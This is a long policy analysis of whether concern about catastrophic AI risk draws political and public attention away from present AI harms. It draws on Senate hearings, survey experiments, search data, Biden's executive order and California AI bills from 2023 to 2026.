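Fellows have plausibly influenced laws on other subjects. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes how several of the society's fellows contributed to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear energy. The society is describing a programme it sponsors, but it names the people and the law. Blumenthal's office, by contrast, would not tell Bordelon whether its Horizon fellow was working on licensing.

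### How AI ethics reached the government

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a set of non-binding principles on discrimination, privacy and people's right to have a human consider their case. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work as a senior official. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, computer scientists who study the fairness of algorithms, came from universities to help write it. They could write the administration's policy from inside, while a fellow in Congress can only advise a member, who must then persuade colleagues.

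*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also indirectly paid the salary of that office's later chief of staff and had similar arrangements for other staff. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an AI ethics group, and objected that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Such payments don't prove that Schmidt influenced the Blueprint or, in Horizon's case, that Open Philanthropy influenced a bill.

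In 2021, Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, recruited Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as advisers on AI. All three came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies. The commission can investigate companies under existing consumer-protection law, so its advisers did not have to wait for new legislation from Congress. Kak and West later returned to run AI Now.

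AI ethics groups also approached Congress. Bordelon reported that in September 2023 the ACLU, the Algorithmic Justice League, Public Citizen, Data for Black Lives and others held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought the safety network was still better funded and "much more coordinated" than this alliance. Foundations on the ethics side have also paid for training. Ford gave $500,000 for 2022 to 2024 to a programme that prepares technologists for policy work, according to Ford Foundation's *The Aspen Institute*.

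Cruz saw the two camps as part of the same push for regulation, and he investigated both kinds of access. In 2024 he asked the Federal Trade Commission and three other agencies whether outside organisations were supplying their AI staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He also investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes as a non-profit with federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI".

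### Who got a seat in the Senate?

Schumer held nine closed AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023, with more than 150 guests in all. About half the guests at the first were current or former heads of technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Raji, the civil-rights leader Maya Wiley and the heads of several unions also attended. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy, copyright and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, all of which involve present harms. Two Horizon fellows were in the room at the first forum, but only one forum in the series was mainly about catastrophic risks.

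Public hearings leave a better record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Blumenthal chaired it. The study lists the affiliations of all 21 witnesses, which fall into these groups:

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Researchers with industry ties, or former industry staff | 5 |
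| Academics with no listed industry tie | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Industry was the largest group, but people who spoke only for technology companies made up 38%. The share rises to 62% if it includes five witnesses with other ties, among them Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The study's text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match its own list.

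AI safety was somewhat better represented than AI ethics. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Helen Toner came from CSET. Mitchell and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who works on privacy, most clearly represented AI ethics. No witness came from a civil-rights organisation or a trade union.

Leach also argues that senators absorbed the industry's way of talking about AI, such as the belief that nobody can stop it. In one example, Senator Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist both described AI as a genie out of the bottle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the image from that testimony.

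These hearings cover only one subcommittee. In September 2023, Alstott and CSET's director testified to a different subcommittee about long-term risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### Who has access now?

By 2024 industry lobbyists were overtaking the safety network, even though the network had fellows in important offices. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

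Companies also compete for the attention of permanent staff. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) reports that the Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit with many AI lobbyists among its members, has paid for congressional aides to visit companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that another industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin while Congress was preparing to consider AI legislation, and that they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A trip costs far less than a year's salary and reaches staff who will still be there after a fellow has left.

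Personal access to President Trump can matter more than foundation money or staff. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped persuade him not to sign an executive order on AI in May 2026. Trump later signed a version with a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government before release. Sacks was by then outside the administration but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, whose members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

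AI ethics has lost more of its direct access than AI safety has. Its researchers held appointed jobs in the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025. Most of Biden's senior AI staff have since gone to universities and think tanks, according to *Biden's AI Policy Team* in Pirate Wires. AI safety also lost allies in the White House, but the new order assigns work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies concerned with hacking and national security. Those agencies have more use for someone who can test a dangerous model than for a specialist in hiring discrimination.

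Horizon has adapted to this demand by starting a fellowship to place AI security experts in federal offices quickly and running a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. Past participants have gone on to the think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

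The government is also recruiting its own technologists. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* describes a federal programme of that name that aims to hire 1,000 a year, more than ten times as many people as Horizon placed in its first four years. If it comes close to that number, agencies will depend much less on foundations for technical staff. But the programme is for the executive branch and mainly promotes the use of AI, so congressional offices writing rules for AI will still need outside help.

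Caleb Watney, who now leads Coefficient Giving's policy work in Washington, co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and technological progress. That background should help him with Republicans who distrust regulation, but it may do less to reassure AI ethics groups that already think the safety camp is too close to the industry.

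## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Concern about catastrophe probably doesn't draw much of the public's attention away from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about extinction made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently make them less concerned about discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs. But critics of AI safety were mainly worried about Congress, where there is much less evidence. Theories of how problems reach a legislature give reasons to expect that attention to catastrophe would displace attention to present harms, and also reasons to expect that attention to both would grow.

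### Limited room on the agenda

In *The rise and fall of social problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts and legislative committees. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", because newspapers have limited pages and senators have limited time. *Celebrity status* summarises the model as one in which a few problems become celebrities. A larger number hold some attention because professionals and activists sustain it, and most receive little.

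In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, problems compete with one another for attention, and so do rival definitions of the same problem. AI competes with housing for news coverage, while people who see AI as a source of discrimination compete with people who see it as a source of catastrophe. A warning about extinction could therefore increase coverage of AI while reducing the share that goes to present harms. Hilgartner and Bosk also describe feedback between arenas. A newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which leads to more stories, so a dramatic claim can draw attention to a subject well beyond the claim's first audience.

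Public attention depends on events as well as claims. Scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public attention until the heat and drought of summer 1988. The release of ChatGPT may have had a similar effect for AI, which would partly explain the growth of both AI ethics and AI safety.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why a legislature's attention comes in bursts. Most of the time, specialised committees handle many subjects in parallel and policy hardly changes. Now and then party leaders take up a subject, but they can deal with only a few at once. The laws and agencies they create can then last for decades. Two concerns about one technology could both gain from such a burst, but the one used to define the problem during the burst would have an advantage for years. For example, an agency set up to test AI models for weapons risks will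 probably still be testing for them after press coverage has faded.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. This "policy window" soon closes, so it favours whoever already has a draft. Kingdon also noticed spillovers, in which a success in one area opens a window in a neighbouring one because politicians want to repeat it and the winning coalition is still in place. Concern about catastrophe is more likely to displace attention to present harms because windows are short, though spillovers also make it more likely that attention to both will grow.

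Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would run out of time for AI and stop paying attention after one attempt. "There's a sense that we get one shot", he said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesperson replied in the same article that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Although analysts can do both, a committee may still have time for only one bill.

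The subject still has Congress's attention three years later. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in autumn 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act after months of negotiation. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it a comprehensive safety bill for the most advanced models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that Congress has also acted on a present harm by passing the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

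Taken literally, the "one shot" fear was therefore wrong. A weaker version may still be right, because continued attention to AI doesn't guarantee another good chance to pass a broad law on discrimination or privacy. Two of these three measures are about the most advanced models.

### When a growing field helps everyone in it

Research on how new kinds of organisation spread is more hopeful. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987) examines the founding of national labour unions in the United States from 1836 to 1985. In the models that fitted best, the number of existing unions had a curved effect on the number of new ones. Density dependence, the theory that grew out of this work, holds that additional organisations at first make new foundings more likely and later make them less likely.

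When there are few organisations of a kind, each new one makes the kind more familiar to donors, recruits and officials. Once it is familiar, another organisation adds little legitimacy but still needs money, staff and an audience. A simple form of the model is:

founding rate ∝ exp(aN − bN²)

N is the number of existing organisations, a measures the gain in legitimacy and b measures competition. The founding rate rises until N reaches a/(2b) and then falls. If a is 0.04 and b is 0.0002, the peak comes at 100 organisations. Adding one organisation raises the rate by about 3% when there are 20 and lowers it by about 3% when there are 180.

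The same thing could happen in AI policy. The first group to ask a senator for a meeting about AI has to explain why the subject matters. The fiftieth group can skip that explanation but has to compete with the other 49 for the senator's time. If the two camps were still in the early phase in 2023, a new AI safety group could have made it easier for an AI ethics group to get a meeting.

The answer depends on whether officials see the two camps as one kind of organisation. If a senator's staff think of both simply as "AI" groups, each camp can benefit from the other's early growth. If they see two different kinds, one camp can compete with the other without lending it any legitimacy. *Competition and Cooperation* gives examples of rivalry between related kinds of organisation. Craft unions held back industrial unions, and in Israel the moshavim, villages of small farmers, held back the kibbutzim,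 which farmed communally.

Nobody seems to have estimated a and b for AI groups, so we can't say where the peak is or whether the field has passed it. In other fields the early boost is positive on average but varies widely. The theory is also about founding organisations, and a field can keep adding groups while each gets less of a legislator's time.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

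The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

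Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
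|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only the one from February is statistically significant after adjustment. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

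The drop of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses that threshold. It did not reappear in the larger June sample. But the June participants were all American, while half of those in May were British, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect in Britain. The format also changed, from each person rating one statement of each kind in May to rating all of them in June.

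Across the experiments, people started out more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants saw five headlines once. Participants could also raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, whereas a committee has limited time to divide between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

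### Searches and followers

In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for displacement outside the laboratory. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on his analysis for its claim that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady. Grunewald worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety camp, and Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, is at the Future of Life Institute. These ties don't make the data wrong, but they are reasons to examine it closely.

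Grunewald compared Google searches before and after the surge of concern about extinction in spring 2023. He also used a regression on data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations linked to present harms. He controlled for general interest in AI, since a big AI story could raise searches for all of them at once. He measured effects in standard deviations, which are based on how much searches for each topic usually vary.

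| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

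Ten of the 14 estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two were positive (for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, and for the Algorithmic Justice League), and two were negative (for copyright and "AI ethics"). Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his finding of no displacement, and he noted that people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. But his model also estimates that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for "AI ethics", the name of the field, with an interval wholly below zero.

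Searches for both topics still rose a good deal after the surge. According to the model, they would have risen more without it, which would count as displacement under the test in the first section.

Grunewald admitted that his model leaves out other causes and called the evidence weak. I trust it even less than he did, because of a check he ran on well-known figures in AI safety.

The model estimates that interest in existential risk raised searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky by only 0.1, a quarter of its estimated effect on searches for Bender. Yet Yudkowsky is the best-known person warning of extinction from AI, and had just called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down, while Bender is one of the leading sceptics. The model may therefore be picking up something else, such as the news stories in which those sceptics appeared.

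Twitter follower counts show a similar pattern to most of the searches. AI ethics advocates' follower growth did not slow during the surge and seems to have sped up. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around then or soon after. Journalists covering the extinction warnings needed critics to quote, which may have brought those critics new readers. But some new followers may have come for the argument about extinction and have little interest in hiring software.

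Grunewald also considered environmental politics, where emissions cause both a present harm, air pollution, and a larger, more distant one, climate change. People rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, although polluted air contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. He did not count this as proof that concern about both kinds of harm can coexist, because rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under better control. Their experience may not apply to AI, where neither the present harms nor the catastrophic risks are under control.

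*Examining Popular Arguments* concedes there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current systems may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about existential risk may think this would do little good.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Legislators' offices, unlike survey participants, are short of time. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run a research laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information. Both kinds dealt with either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. A control group got only basic information about the think tank. The researchers counted clicks on the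 material and registration for or attendance at a webinar.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* found that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Offices were as interested in ethics as in economics, regardless of party. Those in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage.

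Legislators were therefore open to hearing about present harms a year before ChatGPT. The experiment can't show whether they remained so after the extinction debate, and none of the emails was about catastrophe. Each office received only one message, so the ethical and economic versions never competed for the same office's attention. A click takes a few seconds and shows much less commitment than holding a hearing.

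In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether Congress follows the public. He collected 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and sorted them by subject using keywords. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets that week, 22% above its average of 6.7.

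The link depended on what the public was discussing:

- **Innovation and the economy:** congressional tweets on the subject rose by 20%, a statistically significant increase.
- **Ethics:** they rose by 13%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.15).
- **International competition:** they rose by 4%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Even so, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half over those three years, while the share that discussed competition with other countries rose from almost none to about a quarter. A tweet could count under both subjects, so one share could grow without the other shrinking. Public tweeting about ethics barely grew, so the change in Congress probably came from somewhere else, such as researchers, campaigners or the press.

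If Congress doesn't closely follow the public on ethics, the steady public concern about present harms that Hoes and Gilardi report does little to stop those harms from losing space on the agenda. Schiff's evidence can't show whether one camp gained at the other's expense, because his ethics category included safety. The tweets he studied also date from before the surge of 2023, and an outside event could have moved both the public and Congress.

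### Which risks move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,063 Americans by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments on AI risk. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and had to pick the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, which was enough to rank the messages without asking anyone to put all 18 in order.

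Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and ranked only fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, one of the groups where it did better.

This counts against the idea that extinction crowds out the public's other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 warnings. The subject therefore can't have drawn much public attention away from others. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

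The results are mixed for AI ethics, because messages about inequality were also among those that people often found least persuasive. Work on discrimination could lose attention to other present harms, such as job losses and harm to children, as well as to catastrophe. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers, for example, may do nothing for a man wrongly arrested because of face recognition.

The survey has two main weaknesses. It measured what people said would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, and many who say so never do it. It also used only three messages per theme, so one badly written message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

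Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use the issues of jobs and children to build demand for "structural measures" against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. If AI safety groups follow this advice, they will put more money into publicising present harms. AI ethics groups might welcome the publicity but object if the resulting laws covered only the most advanced models.

### From public concern to committee time

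News coverage is one link between the public and a legislature, and it doesn't seem to have been mainly about extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared AI coverage in several countries and found that outlets tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. Priorities varied between countries and, in the US, with an outlet's politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) treats existential risk as one of several categories, which also include child abuse material and over-reliance on AI. These comparisons don't show what editors would have printed without the warnings of 2023.

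*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found worry about losing control of AI was already growing before 2023. A comparison of coverage before and after spring 2023 will therefore miss part of that worry's effect on attention to present harms.

A few people decide what a committee does. The chair picks the subjects, staff suggest witnesses, and party leaders choose which bills get a vote. Someone could persuade those people that extinction is the urgent problem without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible, an effect that the experiments on readers can't test.

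Policymakers can resist a focus on catastrophe. A House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's examples were cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material, which are not the main concerns of most AI ethics groups.

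An updated version of Schiff and Schiff's experiment would help answer this question. Researchers could send some legislators' offices a briefing on catastrophic risk from AI and others a briefing on an unrelated subject, then invite all of them to a session on AI discrimination. Lower attendance from the first group would be direct evidence of displacement, while higher attendance would be evidence that concern about catastrophe draws legislators to AI issues in general.

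The record of Congress in 2023 and 2024 gives only rough indications so far. By Grunewald's count, members introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, election interference, deepfakes and other subjects between June and November 2023. But introducing a bill takes little of a committee's time, and most bills go no further.

The six Senate hearings that Leach studied are better evidence because they took 15 hours of a subcommittee's time. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so at least a third of the hearings focused on present harms. Nobody knows how the subcommittee would have spent those hours without the extinction debate. It might have held a hearing on hiring discrimination, or held fewer hearings on AI.

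Leach argues that senators did neglect present harms, but she attributes this mainly to the industry's emphasis on AI's benefits and the need to compete with China. Sam Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer, and admitted that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said that a pause, which many people in AI safety wanted, wasn't going to happen. In Leach's account, optimism about AI did more than fear of it to draw attention away from discrimination. However, she was looking for the industry's influence and didn't count how often senators raised each subject, so she could have missed cases in which talk of catastrophe had the same effect.

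## Have laws on catastrophic risk displaced laws on present harms?

Laws on catastrophic risk have probably not displaced laws on present harms in the United States. California offers the best evidence, because both kinds of bill went through the same legislature to the same governor. People who fought over the failed bills there mostly blamed industry lobbying, cost and vague drafting. In Britain, a government institute dropped bias from its work in 2025 while keeping catastrophic risks, but ministers' priorities explain that better than pressure from AI safety advocates.

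### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the heads of the leading AI companies had warned that AI posed a risk of extinction. The order addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. One part, for which RAND had supplied drafts, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also called for a system to screen purchases of synthetic DNA. Other parts dealt with privacy, workers' rights, and discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice.

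The catastrophic-risk provisions did not delay the others. The reporting rule and a meeting of the government's civil-rights offices were both due within 90 days, and both were completed by the end of January 2024. In March the White House budget office told agencies to put safeguards on AI that affects people's rights, and to stop using any system that still lacked them in December. Guidance on tenant screening and principles for employers followed in May.

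An AI ethics advocate could fairly say that safety got the better deal from Biden's order, because the reporting rule was binding on companies, while most of the order's measures on private-sector discrimination were guidance on existing law. But Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a national-security law from 1950. He had no similar power to order companies to test hiring software for bias, and leaving out the reporting rule would not have given him one.

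President Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order's reporting rule for developers of powerful AI models lapsed before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent version. The repeal also ended the order's instructions on discrimination and workers, though the civil-rights laws behind them stayed in force. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its AI rules for agencies with new ones that kept some safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The order's protections against present harms therefore survived at least as well as its provisions on catastrophic risks.

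### The Senate's roadmap

In May 2024 Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy, based on their closed forums the previous autumn. Its most specific proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and innovation outside defence. It addressed discrimination and long-term risks mostly by inviting committees to consider legislation.

AI Now, Accountable Tech and other groups replied to the senators' roadmap with a "shadow report". They complained that the senators had listened to civil society and then largely adopted the priorities of big technology companies. They criticized the industry and the public money it stood to receive. The roadmap contained no strong proposals on catastrophe, which suggests that fear of catastrophe had not pushed civil rights out of it.

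### California from 2023 to 2026

If the two agendas compete for room in California's legislature, bills on present harms should do worst in the years when bills on catastrophic risk do best. The table shows the main bills.

| Year | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No major bill | First bill on automated decisions fails |
| 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed | AB 2930 stalls |
| 2025 | SB 53 signed | SB 243 signed; SB 7 and AB 1064 vetoed; AB 1018 postponed |
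| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1864 signed | SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331, AB 1883 and SB 1119 signed; AB 1018 gets no final vote |

Only 2025 fits that pattern, and only in part. In 2024 both agendas lost, and in 2026 both did well.

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, citing the burden on AI companies, the state's lead in the industry and the bill's breadth, according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made companies assess automated decision tools for discrimination, but it never reached Newsom. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, listed the defeat of both bills among its wins for the year. Neither the AI ethics camp nor the AI safety camp gained from the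 other's loss. Bauer-Kahan's idea had also failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so it could fail without competition from an AI safety bill.

#### The losses of 2025

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. That same month Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, her third bill on automated decisions. It would have given people the right to be told when an algorithm had helped decide whether they got a job, a flat or a loan, to correct errors, and to appeal.

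LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reports that the bill had more than 70 opponents, including large technology companies, hospitals, the investor Andreessen Horowitz and the body that makes policy for the state's courts. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to defeat it that week than for any other AI bill. She thought it could have passed, but its supporters chose to wait so they could work with the governor. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) also reported that the industry's concerns had helped to stop the bill.

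Cost was the other main complaint. The courts' policy body estimated it at up to $300 million a year and warned that judges might lose the risk scores they use before trial, the kind of tool Encode was founded to oppose. Estimates in the hundreds of millions are hard to reconcile with a state report from May, which concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems.

Senator Wiener wrote SB 53, but his request to shelve AB 1018 is probably not evidence of displacement. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, shows that AB 1018 went to the inactive file on 13 September 2025 "at the request of Senator Wiener". Bauer-Kahan had announced the delay the day before, and an Assembly member needs a senator to handle her bill on the Senate floor, so Wiener was most likely carrying out her decision. He had also voted for AB 1018 in committee that July, according to the Office of Senate Floor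 Analyses' *AB 1018*.

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had worried about Horizon's fellows in 2023, came closest to blaming competition. She told the news site CalMatters that it was disappointing AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". She may have meant that people who could have fought for the bill were busy with something else. But she compared the delay to the corporate pressure she had seen while helping with a state report on generative AI, so she seems to have mainly blamed the industry.

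Newsom vetoed two other bills on present harms that autumn. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have regulated how employers use automated decisions to discipline or fire people. McNerney had already removed workers' right to appeal, but Newsom still found the bill too broad, according to CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025). AB 1064 would have restricted chatbots for children. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that its original text also banned social scoring and some uses of face recognition on children. Newsom instead signed SB 243, a chatbot bill that addressed the same present harm, but EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* points out that AB 1064 had more substantial limits.

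SB 53 may still have hurt the other bills indirectly, because a governor who has just signed a famous AI law has less need to sign another to look tough on the industry. But nobody involved seems to have said so, and lobbying had also removed safety and liability provisions from SB 53 itself, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Events the next year also make this explanation less likely.

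#### The unions' success in 2026

Newsom signed most of what the unions wanted in 2026. SB 947, McNerney's successor to SB 7, forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based on an automated system's output alone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker can ask what data was used. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Another law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets harmed children or their parents sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

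The change owed a lot to Newsom's expected run for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that labour leaders had told him their support would depend on a package of nine AI bills, and that he signed seven. Business groups opposed SB 947 on much the same grounds as SB 7, which suggests that the politics had changed more than the arguments. California was also still passing laws on catastrophic risk. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom signed AB 1864, which requires companies that sell synthetic genes to check their customers and the genes they send out.

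McNerney wrote one AI safety bill and one AI ethics bill, and both became law. His SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess the risks of large AI models. Bauer-Kahan wrote its companion, AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Her registry bill passed, but AB 1018 appears to have failed again. It was ready for a Senate vote on 30 August, a day before the session ended, and on 1 September GovBuddy's *AB 1018* still listed it as waiting for one.

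AB 1018 is the state's most likely case of displacement. Bauer-Kahan has limited influence and used some of it on auditors, and floor time is scarcest on the last day. But legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills that day, including SB 947, so they could presumably have made time for AB 1018 if it had had the votes. The auditor registry may later help AI ethics, because a law on discrimination would also need qualified auditors.

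California's legislature has room for many technology bills, and the fear that politicians would attempt AI legislation only once never described it well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, followed nearly 100 technology bills in the two-year session, according to Alajaji (2026) in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. Appropriations committees, which can kill bills without explanation, decided the fate of more than 30 technology and AI bills in a single day, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*.

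Laws on some present harms face powerful opponents and have no union behind them. California's legislature has now failed five times to regulate the surveillance cameras sold by the company Flock (Johnson, 2026, *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*). Work on catastrophic risk probably didn't cause those failures.

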